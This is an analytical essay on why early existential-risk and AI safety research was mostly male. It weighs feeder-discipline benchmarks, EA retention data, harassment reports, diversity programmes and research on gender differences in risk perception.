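### A benchmark for the early institutes

The next step is to combine these shares according to how much the field drew on each subject. If a fraction *w* of a field's researchers come from a subject and a fraction *s* of the people in that subject are women, then a field that recruits without regard to gender should have this share of women:

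*w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + *w*₃*s*₃ + …

Nobody kept a full record of what early existential-risk researchers had studied. The nearest thing is *X-Risk Roll Call*, a list of 68 people and their degrees that a LessWrong user compiled in June 2013. It includes 36 people associated with FHI or MIRI, some of them interns or associates. By the highest qualification listed, 28 of the 36 came from the five subjects in the reply:

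| Subject | People | Women among US doctorates, 2013 | Expected number of women |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | 15 | 20.7% | 3.1 |
| Philosophy | 5 | 31.2% | 1.6 |
| Computer science | 4 | 16.1% | 0.6 |
| Economics | 3 | 35.2% | 1.1 |
| Physics | 1 | 18.4% | 0.2 |
| All five | 28 | 23.4% | 6.6 |

Sorting people this way takes some judgement. Several had studied two of the subjects, and Robin Hanson, an economist, has a doctorate in social science.

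At the benchmark of 23%, the list of 28 people would include between six and seven women. It has three, all of them mathematicians: Anna Salamon, Anja Heinisch and Benja Fallenstein. A random draw of 28 people from a pool with 23% women would include three or fewer women about 8% of the time. With the British shares, the benchmark falls to 18% and the chance rises to about 21%. Three of the 15 mathematicians on the list are women, which almost exactly matches the share of women in mathematics.

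The other eight people fit the reply less well. Yudkowsky has no degree listed, and the remaining seven studied engineering, law, neuroscience, genetics, psychology or business. Most of those subjects have far more women than mathematics, and seven people drawn from them should include about three women, but all seven were men. Adding them raises the benchmark to 28% and lowers the observed share of women to 8% of the full 36.

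The list is incomplete, however. It leaves out Rebecca Roache, who joined FHI in 2006, and Katja Grace, who later appeared on MIRI's research staff. Including both would raise the share of women to 13%, although the compiler presumably missed some men too.

### How much the weights matter

FHI hired more philosophers than MIRI did, and the mix of subjects at both institutes changed over time. The table below shows how the benchmark changes with the mix. The first row uses the list's own weights, and the other rows use assumed weights chosen to cover a wide range.

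| Mix of subjects | With US doctorates | With UK authorships |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FHI and MIRI people on the 2013 list, five subjects | 23% | 18% |
| Assumed: one-fifth from each of the five subjects | 24% | 19% |
| Assumed: 50% philosophy, 20% mathematics, 15% computer science, 15% economics | 27% | 22% |
| Assumed: 60% computer science, 25% mathematics, 15% physics | 18% | 17% |
| Assumed: 25% political science, 15% law, 20% each from philosophy, economics and computer science | 33% | 28% |

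The American column uses the 2013 shares, except for law, where it uses the 2024 share. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics counted only 73 law doctorates in 2023, 34.2% of them earned by women. Using 34.2% for law instead would lower the last benchmark from 33% to 32%.

For the four mixes without politics and law, the benchmark ranges only from 17% to 27%. The benchmark is a weighted average, which can't be lower than its lowest component, so no mix of the five subjects could bring it below 16% with the American figures or 14% with the British ones.

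Other choices affect the benchmarks about as much as the weights do. Using the combined figure for mathematics and statistics would raise the first American benchmark from 23% to 28%. Going back to 1994 would lower it to about 20%, if women's share in mathematics proper has risen in step with the combined figure. The benchmark may also be a little low for the roughly half of the 28 people who had no doctorate, because women's share of a subject is often higher among students who stop earlier.

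These results support the reply for the founding institutes. Women were 17% of the researchers in the pooled 2023 staff count, with an interval of 10–28%, which is compatible with every mix of the five subjects. By the American figures, the source subjects alone would lower a field's share of women from 50% to 23%, about four-fifths of the drop to 17%. By the British figures, they would account for nearly all of the drop.

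Over CSER's whole history, about 36% of its researchers and managers were women, a higher share than any of the benchmarks above. It may have recruited from a wider range of subjects, or been better at attracting women from the same ones. Either way, a centre for existential risk didn't have to be as male as FHI was in 2023.

### What MATS applicants wanted to study

If academic background explains much of the imbalance, the AI safety topics with the most male interest should be those closest to the most male-dominated academic subjects. Data on the 719 MATS applicants fits that prediction. Interest in mechanistic interpretability skewed most towards men, and interest in AI governance skewed most towards women. MATS measured the skew by subtracting the percentage of women interested in each topic from the percentage of men.

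MATS suggested that the interpretability result reflects software engineering and physics, where it estimated that about 80% of people are men, and that the governance result reflects the humanities, where most are women. Cooperative AI, which studies how AI systems can work together and with people, also attracted relatively more women.

The pattern fits the reply well because all these people applied to the same programme, with the same reputation and application form. A general reluctance among women to join the AI safety community would have reduced the number of women interested in each topic, but it wouldn't explain why the women who did apply leaned towards governance.

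Even with these figures, most people interested in governance could have been men. In a hypothetical round with 180 women and 540 men, 40% of the women and 25% of the men might choose governance. It would then be the topic that skewed most towards women, but 72 women and 135 men would have chosen it.

The published figures also don't show that training was the cause. Men and women with the same degree might prefer different topics, or women with technical degrees might have heard that governance teams were more welcoming. Separating these explanations would require comparing male and female applicants with the same degree, such as physics, and the published breakdown doesn't do that. The "humanities" are also a poor stand-in for the subjects that governance draws on, since philosophy is mostly male.

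### Alignment research is more male than its sources

The reply fits alignment research less well. Women were 10% of the people AE Studio surveyed in 2024, with an interval of 6–16%. The benchmark for the computing-heavy mix in the table is 18% using 2013 doctorates and 24% using 2024 doctorates. The 2024 benchmark is probably the fairer comparison because the field has so many recent graduates.

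Even a field that recruited only people with AI doctorates would have had more women. Women earned 18.6% of those degrees in the United States in 2023 and 2024 combined, and a random sample of 125 people from that pool would include 13 women or fewer only about 1% of the time. A few narrow specialties are almost as male as alignment research. Women earned 12% of American doctorates in theoretical and mathematical physics in 2024, for example, but alignment researchers have never come mainly from theoretical physics.

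Recruiting through LessWrong may have lowered AE Studio's figure, but women were only 8% of MATS mentors too.

The reply could still hold if alignment drew on an unusual slice of each subject. The comments under *X-Risk Roll Call* offer some support for this. One commenter praised a MIRI associate's perfect score at the International Mathematical Olympiad and wrote that everyone on the list should have some proven achievement "far in excess of the listed educational attainment". Very few medallists at the Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, are girls. If MIRI was looking for people like that associate, women's share of mathematics doctorates overstates their share of its pool.

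This would bring the benchmark closer to the observed share, but it also weakens the reply as a defence. Universities had trained many women in mathematics who had never won a medal at 17. If the institute passed over them for that reason, its own idea of talent caused the imbalance, and it could have changed that idea. Whether it should have depends on how well teenage contest results predict good alignment research, which nobody seems to have tested.

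Much the same applies to recruitment through LessWrong, whose readership is more male than computer science. Even if the field matched that readership exactly, the disciplines it drew on could not explain the whole gender gap.

### Who chose the subjects

Comparing the field with the disciplines it drew on assumes that the mix of disciplines was fixed, but founders and directors decided where to look for staff. An institute that hires from mathematics rather than law will probably have fewer women, and the gender imbalance in mathematics doesn't excuse this, because the institute chose to recruit there.

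The objection is strongest for AI governance. Questions about treaties, regulation and competition between states belong to political science, law and international relations as much as to computer science, and the field could have drawn on all three from the start. Women earned 38.2% of American doctorates in international relations and national security in 2024, and the shares in political science and law were higher. GovAI's founder, Allan Dafoe, worked on international politics, so he already knew of these subjects.

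For a governance-like mix of disciplines, the benchmark is 28–33% women. Women were 27% of authors on GovAI's early publications, close to the benchmark, but only 18% (three of 17) of authors within GovAI's own network. A random draw of 17 people from a pool with 28% women would include three or fewer women about a quarter of the time, so there may have been no real shortfall.

*X-Risk Roll Call* also lists 12 people at the Skoll Global Threats Fund, a grantmaker whose staff had mostly studied public policy, environmental science, engineering or health. Judging by first names, seven of the 12 were women (58%), compared with three of the 36 people at FHI and MIRI. The same person listed both groups, so bias in who was included is unlikely to explain such a difference. The comparison is imperfect because grantmakers do different work from researchers, but it shows that an organisation could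 work on global threats, and count as part of the same field, without being mostly male.

The compiler was surprised to find several economists and lawyers on the list, and wondered whether their training had helped them. The compiler felt better suited to law school than to graduate mathematics, but doubted that law was the best way into the field. Readers like the compiler, both men and women, were learning from the list that existential risk was a subject for mathematicians.

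The strength of the founders' defence depends on the work they were doing. MIRI wanted to prove theorems about how an advanced AI would reason, and a lawyer could have contributed little to that. FHI's remit was the future of humanity, so it had less reason to rely so heavily on philosophy and mathematics. Still, few social scientists in 2005 were interested in human extinction, and a new institute with three researchers had to hire people who were.

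Broader recruitment could have made the early institutes noticeably less male, but it wouldn't have brought most of them to parity. Moving a fifth of a field's posts from mathematics to political science would raise its benchmark by only about four percentage points. Even a field that hired nobody but political scientists would have been 42% women.

### What a matching figure can hide

A field that matches its benchmark may still have treated women unfairly. Suppose 20% of the people in a subject are women, and they are one and a half times as likely as the men to apply to an institute. If the institute accepts men at one and a half times the rate of women, its staff will still be 20% women, because the extra applications offset the bias.

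The gender imbalance in those disciplines also has causes. A survey described in the Canadian Philosophical Association's *Gender Ratio in Philosophy* asked why some women never take up philosophy and others drop it after an introductory course. The two most important factors were whether students thought of themselves as brilliant and whether they felt they belonged. If similar beliefs keep women out of mathematics and physics, a field that recruits from all three will inherit an imbalance it didn't create. It may also worsen that imbalance if it values brilliance even more than universities do.

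Finally, the disciplines can explain who arrives much more easily than who stays. *Why do EA events attract more men than women?* reports that similar numbers of men and women came to a first effective altruism event in London between 2016 and 2018, but 33 men and eight women went to seven or more. The women may have studied different subjects from the men and found the events less relevant to their work. But if men and women with the same training also returned at different rates, something other than their university training must be the cause.

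## The argument that culture and recruitment kept women out

Another explanation for the shortage of women is that the communities' own culture and recruitment kept them out. On this account, the communities recruited through friends and websites that were already mostly male, argued in ways that put many women off, and mixed work with parties, shared houses and dating, so some women never joined and others soon left. The academic fields that existential-risk researchers came from account for most of the imbalance at the founding institutes, but they don't explain why women are scarcer in alignment research than in computer science. They also may not explain why so few of the women who tried EA events in London became regulars.

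Most of the evidence comes from effective altruism (EA) as a whole, where women are about a quarter of members. The unexplained gap is widest in alignment research, where women are about a tenth of researchers. Much of the evidence also dates from 2018 or later, so it applies to the early institutes only if they shared EA's culture and recruitment practices.

### Who came back

*Why do EA events attract more men than women?* gives the London group's counts of how often people came to its events between 2016 and 2018.

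| Events attended | Men | Women | Share of women |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 473 | 481 | 50% |
| 2–3 | 114 | 83 | 42% |
| 4–6 | 50 | 25 | 33% |
| 7–19 | 33 | 8 | 20% |
| 20 or more | 11 | 4 | 27% |
| All | 681 | 601 | 47% |

About 31% of the men came back at least once, compared with 20% of the women, a difference far too large to be chance. Among people who came at least twice, 45% of the men and 31% of the women reached four events. Among those, 47% of the men and 32% of the women reached seven. At each stage women were about two-thirds as likely as men to carry on, so a group that was 47% women at the door was 21% women among its regulars. (The regulars number 44 men and 12 women. The article's text gives 33 and eight, apparently leaving out people who came 20 times or more.)

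People who first came late in the period had little time to return. If women's share of newcomers was rising, the table overstates how quickly women stopped coming.

Julia Wise (2025), in *History of diversity efforts and trends in EA*, adds that the London organisers judged gender from names and appearance. Men and women were about equally likely to attend talks and reading groups, but women were much less likely to attend socials and strategy meetings. A lack of interest in EA's ideas does not easily explain this pattern, since people went to the talks to hear those ideas.

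### Following one intake across several surveys

The EA Survey seems to be evidence against the idea that women left effective altruism at a higher rate than men. To separate dropout from recruitment, analysts can take everyone who says they joined in a given year, such as 2018, and track the share of women among them in later surveys. New recruits don't affect that share, because they belong to later intakes. If the share falls, women are leaving faster than men, but if it holds steady, both are leaving at the same rate and any difference between old and new intakes must come from recruitment. *EA Survey 2022* made this comparison between men and everyone else, and found no consistent or significant difference in dropout.

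The method could miss quite a large effect in any single intake. Suppose an intake starts with 30% women, and 10% of the men and 15% of the women leave each year. After four years, women will make up 25.4% of those who remain. The fall of less than five points is roughly the margin of error for an intake of 300. A fall of that size in every intake would be harder to miss, so the result is still evidence against a large difference between the rates at which established male and female members left.

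An opt-in survey also can't distinguish people who leave from people who stay but stop answering. Commenters on *EA Survey 2018 Series*, an earlier attempt to estimate retention that Ben Garfinkel co-wrote, pointed out that the questionnaire gets more tedious to fill in each year. If men tire of it sooner than women, the drop in men's responses would hide women's departures.

More importantly, the survey misses people who left before answering it. Someone who goes to one pub evening and doesn't return has little reason to complete a survey of effective altruists months later. In London, 481 of the 601 women came only once. Women could therefore be less likely than men to become members, yet stay about as long once they had. In the survey, this would look like a failure to recruit women, even though they had come to events. Women who had come two or three times also stopped coming sooner than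 men. That is harder to reconcile with the survey, but people can stop going to events and still consider themselves part of EA.

The survey's satisfaction results fit a small gender difference in dropout better than no difference. In *EA Survey 2022*, men rated their satisfaction with the community at 7.31 out of 10 and everyone else at 6.93. Asked on a seven-point scale how likely they were to still be involved in three years, men averaged 5.48 and others 5.26. Both gaps remained after the analysts adjusted for age, engagement and which causes people favoured, so they don't just reflect women's preference for some causes over others. Two years later the gaps were almost the same. They are modest, though, and engagement made about three times as much difference as gender to whether people expected to stay. The survey also missed people who had already left in disgust.

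Even if women left EA faster than men did, that wouldn't by itself show that EA was unusual, because other fields lose women too. Kwiek (2024) compared how long male and female scientists stayed in research and found that the gap had shrunk over time and varied widely between disciplines. A fair test would compare how long women stay in alignment with how long women with similar training stay in, say, university computer science.

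### What people in the field said

SJ Beard, a researcher at CSER, and Suzy Levy, a diversity consultant, conducted the study closest to the founding institutes. In November 2022, CSER invited people in the field to take part in its *New Survey into Diversity and Inclusion in Existential Risk Studies*. Beard and Levy also carried out about a dozen interviews, according to CSER. Their participants included researchers, operational staff and people from advocacy groups and funders.

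In *Diversity and Inclusion in Existential Risk Studies*, Beard and Levy found many different experiences of marginalisation and exclusion, and few people who felt confident about dealing with them. Some interviewees had trouble getting funding or had become unwilling to apply to certain funders, which could cut them off from useful contacts or narrow what they worked on. They worried that this was limiting the field's growth and creativity. Matthew Connelly, CSER's director, responded that making the community more inclusive was one of the centre's top priorities.

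A dozen interviews are a good way to discover what kinds of problem exist. If 20% of people in a field have had a given experience, a random dozen will include at least one of them 93% of the time. But these people volunteered, and those who feel excluded have more reason than others to answer a survey about exclusion. Those who felt excluded enough to leave may never have seen it. Beard and Levy's summary also covers marginalisation of every kind, so it doesn't show that women fared worse than men.

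Other women praised the field. In 2019 the Future of Life Institute published profiles of women working on the future, in which Liv Boeree, who co-founded a charity that raises money for effective causes, called the existential-risk community "extremely welcoming and respectful". Carla Zoe Cremer said colleagues took her ideas seriously, but two years later she reported that senior scholars had tried to stop her and Kemp from publishing their criticism of the field. The profiles were meant to encourage women to join, so they are no more representative than Beard and Levy's volunteers, but they show that not every woman in the field found it hostile.

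The London focus groups have a similar selection problem, because the organiser chose people who had come to the most events. In summer 2018 she held one discussion with four men and another with three women, including herself. Both groups came for the ideas, the company and help with their careers. Both sometimes felt ill-informed or not clever enough, and regulars found that conversations with newcomers became repetitive. The women talked more than the men about lack of time. They were also uncomfortable with anti-feminist views at events and recalled occasional harassment, such as repeated messages from someone they had met. They said it was no worse than elsewhere and not a major factor in whether they came.

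These were the women least likely to have been driven away. The organiser recognised this and proposed interviewing women who had come to at least three events and then stopped.

### Invitations through friends

There is less evidence for the recruitment half of the argument. Bakker and Bos asked about 60 people at an EA conference in Rotterdam in November 2022, some 40 of them women, why EA had so few women. Groups of five discussed causes for 15 minutes and solutions for another 15. Participants suggested that men brought in other men, that university groups looked for members among science and engineering students, and that women saw few women on stage. Some thought men dominated discussions, flirted in professional settings or treated conversation as a competition over who reasoned best.

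Bakker and Bos present these ideas as hypotheses. Some participants had known about EA for only a few weeks, and the organisers' prompts probably influenced the answers. The London organiser replied that recruitment hadn't been the problem there, since nearly as many women as men came to a first event.

Recruitment through friends can slow change, but it keeps a field very male only under fairly strict conditions. Suppose men send 20% of their invitations to women, women send 50% of theirs to women, and everyone is equally likely to accept. If the field is 10% women, 23% of its next recruits will be women, and over many rounds the share of women in the field will settle at about 29%. To keep the field at 10%, men would have to send about 94% of their invitations to other men. This seems unlikely for a general university group but quite plausible for people who found colleagues through LessWrong,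 where 8.4% of survey respondents in 2011 were women.

### The harassment reports of 2023

In February 2023 TIME published the accounts of seven women who said they had experienced misconduct in EA, ranging from harassment to sexual assault. The magazine interviewed more than 30 people and checked the women's accounts against documents and with people the women had told soon afterwards. Many of the women asked for anonymity because a few people and organisations controlled the best jobs. They blamed the misconduct on the shortage of women, the popularity of polyamory, and the overlap between people's jobs, housing and sexual relationships. In March, Bloomberg Businessweek published similar accounts from women around the Bay Area's rationalist community.

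One woman told TIME that an influential man in EA, whose role included steering promising students towards jobs, arranged for her to fly to Britain for an interview. She said she was surprised to learn she was expected to stay in his home, where he made a sexual remark to her. Such an incident could push someone out of a career as well as a social circle, because the man she would have to avoid also influenced whom organisations hired.

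Some of the women's accounts were disputed. TIME described a shared house in San Francisco whose male co-leader faced accusations from two women. He denied the accusations and said that one of the women, his co-leader, was using them to keep control of the house. Only about a third of the residents were effective altruists. Wise handled complaints at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), an Oxford charity that runs EA conferences and supports local groups. She asked how anyone could tell a problem with the community from a problem with the Bay Area. Her team also said that the article misrepresented its work, because it had already banned some of the accused men from its events, had offered help in other cases but received no reply, and hadn't known about the rest.

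Wise told TIME that she had received about 20 complaints a year for seven years, ranging from uncomfortable comments to serious allegations. That makes about 140 complaints, but the total can't show whether EA was better or worse than other places, because EA has no membership list, many victims never complain, and some complaints concern people who attended a single event.

Some critics consider the comparison irrelevant. *Effective Altruism (and the adjacent communities) has a Sexism problem* argues that a movement devoted to doing the most good shouldn't be content with being average. That is a reasonable moral standard, but harassment can explain the gender gap only if it is worse in these communities than in the disciplines they recruited from, or does more damage. If it were equally common in computer science departments, it would already have reduced the number of women in the pool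 of potential recruits.

Unwelcome approaches could do more damage in a mostly male field even if the men there behaved no worse than men elsewhere. Suppose that one man in ten in any group makes an unwelcome approach to a female colleague each year. Each woman would receive an average of 0.1 approaches a year in a group of ten men and ten women, but 0.9, or nine times as many, in a group of 18 men and two women. A doctoral student in the Bay Area described something like this in alignment research. She wrote that most of the senior men who asked her out were respectful, but it seemed that every one she approached for mentoring tried to date her and then avoided her when she declined. She never reported it because no single man had clearly done anything wrong.

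This mechanism would worsen an imbalance inherited from the feeder disciplines. It would also be strongest in alignment research, the most male specialism, where the gender balance of those disciplines explains the least of the imbalance.

### The inquiry and a later case

CEA's community health team had begun its own inquiry in December 2022, before the TIME article, after several women posted about their experiences on the EA Forum. In a post from that period, *I'm a 22-year-old woman involved in Effective Altruism*, a woman wrote that a friend had told her some of their mutual friends in the Bay Area had ranked the women in EA they wanted to sleep with. Low, Oak and Grabowski (2023) announced the inquiry in *Plans for investigating and improving the experience of women...* and said they were open to finding that things were really bad or not all that bad overall.

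They analysed conference feedback, survey data and the team's case records, and a colleague interviewed about 40 women and non-binary people. According to Wise, the team shared its findings with staff and organisers at many EA organisations in 2023 but had not made them public by March 2025. This was a much larger set of interviews than Beard and Levy's, but outsiders can't use it to judge how common the problems were.

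In November 2024 a man on CEA's staff sent colleagues a document that included a sexualised description of the rape of another employee, Frances, who organised EA's main conferences. The assault was unconnected with EA or her work. The managers who received the document, including the chief executive, did nothing to protect her for about nine months. Frances heard about it from one of the recipients and made a formal complaint in August 2025. External lawyers decided that the document was harassment, but CEA expected her to keep working in the same office as its author, and she resigned.

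Frances appealed, and a second investigator found that the conduct was sexual harassment under British law and that CEA hadn't taken reasonable steps to prevent it. She described the case in *CEA's response to sexual harassment*. The chief executive apologised in a comment on her post and said that managers had focused on the complaints about a colleague that were also in the document. The man has left, and CEA has hired an experienced HR manager and begun staff training. Frances doubted that new policies would help, because CEA had already rewritten its harassment policy after an earlier case.

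This case is stronger evidence than an anonymous account because it is supported by independent findings and a resignation. But it is only one case, at an organisation that runs events, and it happened several years after AI governance research began.

### Attempts to fix it

EA organisations have tried many remedies since 2015, which Wise lists in her history. CEA gave its conferences a code of conduct and a contact person for problems, and later added meetups for women and non-binary people. It also wrote a statement of its position on diversity, which Wise dates to 2019. Magnify Mentoring, founded in 2019 under another name, pairs women, non-binary and trans people with mentors. Athena, a research mentoring programme for women in alignment, started in 2024.

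Few of these efforts have measured results. The clearest success on Wise's list is EA Sweden, which changed how it described itself, ran workshops and offered focused career coaching. The number of women among its new members and at its national conference then rose significantly, although other changes in those years may have helped. Several organisations hid applicants' identities in the first stage of hiring, and reported that this didn't seem to bring more people from under-represented groups into the pool. Some organisations that combined several methods came to have a more diverse staff, though not necessarily more diverse leaders.

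Wise also interviewed women who had worked at, or turned down jobs at, four organisations with especially uniform staff. Some of the women disliked being mistaken for visitors or operations staff, and others said that when few women were present, they felt their mistakes would reflect on all of them. In most cases Wise couldn't tell whether the interviews led to any useful changes.

The published evidence on mentoring consists mostly of testimonials. In *Things that can make EA a good place for women*, past Magnify participants credit the programme with helping them apply for jobs or feel at home in EA. This is good evidence that they valued it, but some of them might have found jobs anyway. A programme with more qualified applicants than places could test whether it helps by choosing among them at random and comparing those it accepted with those it turned away a year later.

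Wise notes that women were also unusually well represented among people who joined EA in 2024, but warns that this may fade if fewer of them stay. Crediting the programmes would require evidence that the newcomers had any contact with them, and women's share of all EA Survey respondents fell that year.

### The objection to programmes for women

Opponents of targeted programmes argue that experienced alignment mentors are scarce, and that time reserved for women might have gone to more promising men. They also argue that organisations under pressure to hire women may accept weaker candidates. Critics add that studies linking diverse teams to better results are often poorly designed, and at least one woman who supported a programme in alignment research has conceded this.

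Supporters reply that wider recruitment raises the bar if able women are currently not applying. An institute that picks the best 10 of 100 applicants takes the top 10%. If outreach brings in 30 more people of the same average ability, it can take the top 7.7% without favouring women when choosing among them. As Wise understands it, American and British law generally forbids using gender to make the final choice, with narrow exceptions. EA organisations also tend to tell her that their first and second choices differ greatly.

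This is a better answer to the complaint about standards than to the one about diverted effort. One organisation kept its hiring rounds open until people from under-represented groups had met its criteria, but stopped because its programmes struggled while the posts were empty. Mentoring reserved for women has a similar drawback if it displaces someone better, but helps if it keeps a good researcher who would otherwise have left. Nobody has published the figures needed to compare these effects. How organisers explain their invitations also matters. Women told Wise they found it insulting to hear that organisers had invited them because of their demographics, but not to hear that organisers might have overlooked people like them because of bias.

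## Whether researchers' gender changes the risks they see and the topics they study

The critics' argument depends on men and women noticing different dangers or choosing to study different things. If they don't, an early field with as many women as men would have overlooked the same harms. Psychologists have compared men's and women's judgements of risk for decades, and their best-known result is about white men in particular.

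### The white male effect

*Gender, Race, and Perception of Environmental Health Risks* (Flynn, Slovic and Mertz, 1994) reports a telephone survey of 1,512 American adults in the winter of 1992–93. Respondents rated 25 hazards, including nuclear power, smoking and suntanning, on a four-point scale from almost no health risk to high health risk. White men gave significantly lower ratings than white women for all 25 hazards, and lower ratings than non-white men for most. Non-white men and women differed significantly only on stress. Researchers call this pattern the white male effect. It remained almost as strong after the team adjusted for income, education, politics and several other factors.

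If biology made women more cautious, non-white women should also have given higher risk ratings than non-white men, but the survey found no clear gap between them. Flynn and colleagues therefore looked for social explanations. They suggested that white men may see less risk in the world because they control more of it and benefit more from it, but their data couldn't test this. The survey could also have missed a modest gender gap among non-white people. It included only 214 of them, against 1,275 white people, so its estimate of their gender gap was more than twice as uncertain as its estimate for white people.

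To find which white men accounted for the group's lower average ratings, the team set them aside one at a time, starting with the man who gave the lowest ratings, until the average for the rest matched the average for everyone else in the survey. They set aside 246 of the 616 white men, or 40%, although later papers usually put the group at about 30%. The 246 were richer, better educated and more conservative than the other respondents. About 63% of them trusted the experts and engineers who build, run and regulate nuclear plants, compared with 40% of the others. 64% agreed that future generations could take care of themselves when facing risks from today's technologies, compared with 47% of the others.

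The method can't show that a minority of white men causes the whole effect, though people often cite this as proof that it does. Suppose that ratings follow a bell curve and that being a white man lowers every white man's rating by the same amount, about 0.64 standard deviations. Excluding the lowest 40% of white men would still close the gap, even though every white man had contributed equally to it. The attitudes are also hard to interpret because the 246 men weren't compared with another 124 people, mostly white women, who scored below the highest-scoring of those men. That comparison would have shown whether the attitudes were typical of white men who see little risk or of anyone who does.

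### Worldview as an explanation

Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2007) proposed a more specific explanation in *Culture and Identity-Protective Cognition* and tested it on 1,800 people. They argued that people tend to dismiss a claim of danger when the claim threatens an activity that gives people like them their standing. For instance, a man whose community admires him for running a chemical plant has a motive to doubt that the plant is poisoning anyone.

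They measured whether each person thought society should distribute respect and opportunities by rank and social role (a hierarchical view) or equally (an egalitarian one). They also measured whether each person thought people should fend for themselves (an individualistic view) or depend on one another. According to Kahan's summary for the Cultural Cognition Project, white men who were both hierarchical and individualistic were so sceptical of environmental and gun risks that they made white men as a whole look unusual. These men made up less than a sixth of the population. Once the analysis took them into account, the white male effect disappeared.

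The theory also applies to women. *Gender, Race, and Risk Perception*, a 2005 draft, argued that women with traditional views gain much of their standing from motherhood and family life, so they are likely to be most protective in those areas. The survey therefore asked about the risks of abortion as well as guns and pollution.

If Kahan and colleagues are right, replacing half the men in a field with women of the same outlook would barely change which risks its researchers take seriously. Recruiting people with a different outlook, whatever their sex, would have more effect. This would weaken the simplest version of the critics' argument, but it fits the argument of Cremer and Kemp, who mainly criticized the field's values.

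Shared training doesn't seem to remove the gender gap, however. Flynn and colleagues cite earlier research in which women physical scientists saw more risk in nuclear technologies than men in the same profession did. That comparison is more relevant to the critics' argument than any survey of the public.

### Replications and failures

*Gender, race, and perceived risk* (Finucane and colleagues, 2000) reports a second American survey in which white men's risk ratings again differed from those of other groups, though less clearly than in the first. The pattern may also not be limited to white men. The 2005 draft by Kahan and colleagues cites a study in which Taiwanese-American men rated health and technology risks about as low as white men did.

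The effect looks different in Sweden. A national survey of 1,472 people in the winter of 2005 found no significant difference between men and women in how much risk they perceived, though people with foreign backgrounds perceived more than people born in Sweden. The researchers attributed the lack of a gender difference to Sweden's relative equality between the sexes. Olofsson and Öhman (2015), using Swedish surveys from 2005 to 2008, did find some gender differences. Men rated familiar risks and "dread" risks (frightening and potentially catastrophic ones) lower than women did, but rated risks that people can control higher.

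An American survey that failed to replicate the effect is less informative. Vital Record's *Not black and white differences in perceived risk* describes a survey of 150 people in which most respondents, regardless of race or gender, considered living near pollution a health risk. Only 28% (about 42 people) were white, and perhaps 20 of those were men, so the survey could easily have missed a real difference.

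The white male effect is therefore a fairly reliable finding about how Americans rate familiar hazards, but it doesn't describe men in general. The critics' claim is about which dangers come to mind in the first place. Studies of the effect don't test this, even in the United States, because researchers choose the dangers that people rate, as with the list of 25.

### Why a mostly male field worried so much

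The early field was made up mostly of white men, and they founded institutes to warn that AI might kill everyone. The white male effect doesn't easily explain this, because it implies that such a group would have played down the dangers of a new technology.

One answer is that worried people selected themselves into the field. The average level of worry among 100 million men is a poor guide to how worried the few hundred who built their careers around one risk are. Suppose worry about AI follows a bell curve and men's average is 0.2 standard deviations below women's. If one woman in 1,000 is worried enough to change careers, about one man in 2,000 will be too, or still 50,000 in every 100 million men.

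Self-selection by worry explains why the men in the field were worried, but not why most of the field was male. If worry made women twice as likely as men to join, a pool of potential recruits that was 20% women would produce a field that was 33% women. Worry alone would therefore make the field less male than the disciplines it recruits from, so some other kind of selection, such as recruitment through LessWrong, would have to counteract it.

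A survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that those who knew least about AI safety were the least concerned about catastrophe. This could reflect self-selection, since worried people have more reason to read about safety, but it could equally be that reading about safety makes people worried.

People are also much more likely to believe in the danger than to act on it. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported on a poll of 3,008 American voters in which 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6% ranked AI among their two most important issues. The founders may have stood out less for their estimate of the risk than for their readiness to devote their careers to it.

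The founders may also have differed in politics and values from the white men who show the effect. In AE Studio's 2024 survey, about 55% of alignment researchers described themselves as politically progressive and only four people as conservative. They scored low on respect for authority and tradition, though they leaned towards valuing individual liberty. Kahan found no white male effect among egalitarians for environmental risks. If the founders of the 2000s resembled these later researchers, his theory gives no reason to expect them to dismiss the risk. The founders also cared far more about future generations than Flynn's low-risk men seem to have.

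Extinction from AI may also be a different kind of hazard from those in the 1990s survey, which asked about things that already existed, many of them products of established industries. When Bostrom and Yudkowsky began writing, nobody made a living from superintelligent AI, so a warning about it threatened hardly anyone's standing. Kahan (Cultural Cognition Project, 2012) also noted that the usual lists of hazards leave out the things that frighten hierarchical, individualistic white men. But extinction sounds like a dread risk, and Swedish men rated such risks lower than Swedish women did.

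Crawford's answer, that people worry about what could happen to them, is the most favourable to the critics. If it is right, rich white men could worry less than other people about AI as a whole and still rank extinction first among its risks. This would resolve the puzzle, because the white male effect is only about how much people worry overall.

Surveys could distinguish these explanations. If self-selection explains the puzzle, students who later join the field should already be more worried than classmates of the same sex and subject. If the kind of hazard explains it, existential-risk researchers should rate ordinary hazards such as pesticides as low as other white men do, but rate AI higher. If concern for oneself explains it, well-off men who have never heard of the field should still rate extinction further above discrimination than other people do.

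Polls offer a rough test of the last prediction. In August 2025, YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked 1,128 American adults to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction. Among people with family incomes above $100,000, 21% chose AI, compared with 15% of those with incomes below $50,000. This difference fits Crawford's prediction, but a six-point gap between groups this small could easily be chance. White respondents chose AI no more often than Black or Hispanic respondents. The question also left out discrimination, so the results can't show how people rank it against extinction risk from AI.

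Most people also say their worries extend beyond themselves. *What concerns people about AI?*, by Travis M., reports how 403 Americans rated their concern about AI in October 2025. About 43% were more concerned about its effects on society than on their own lives, and only 2.4% were more concerned about themselves. But people may picture society as made up of people like them, in which case Crawford's argument could still hold.

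### How men and women differ over AI

Surveys that ask directly about AI find a consistent gender gap. Pew Research Center's *The gender gap in AI* (2026) covers 5,119 American adults, and UMBC Institute of Politics' *Gender Differences in Concerns About Artificial Intelligence* (2025) covers Maryland. The table compares some of their results with those of the August 2025 YouGov poll.

| Source | Answer | Men | Women |
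| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pew Research Center | AI will be bad for society over 20 years | 36% | 43% |
| Pew Research Center | AI will be good for society over 20 years | 22% | 11% |
| Pew Research Center | AI is advancing too quickly | 58% | 68% |
| UMBC Institute of Politics | Very concerned about AI replacing jobs | 50% | 67% |
| YouGov | Feel negative about AI | 35% | 43% |
| YouGov | Feel positive about AI | 34% | 16% |
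| YouGov | AI is among the likeliest causes of extinction | 16% | 17% |

Women were more negative than men about AI on every general question, but almost exactly as likely to name it as a cause of extinction. This doesn't show that men and women consider extinction equally likely, because respondents chose from a list, and someone who thought every catastrophe on it more probable might still have picked the same three. The one-point gap also has a margin of error of nearly six points.

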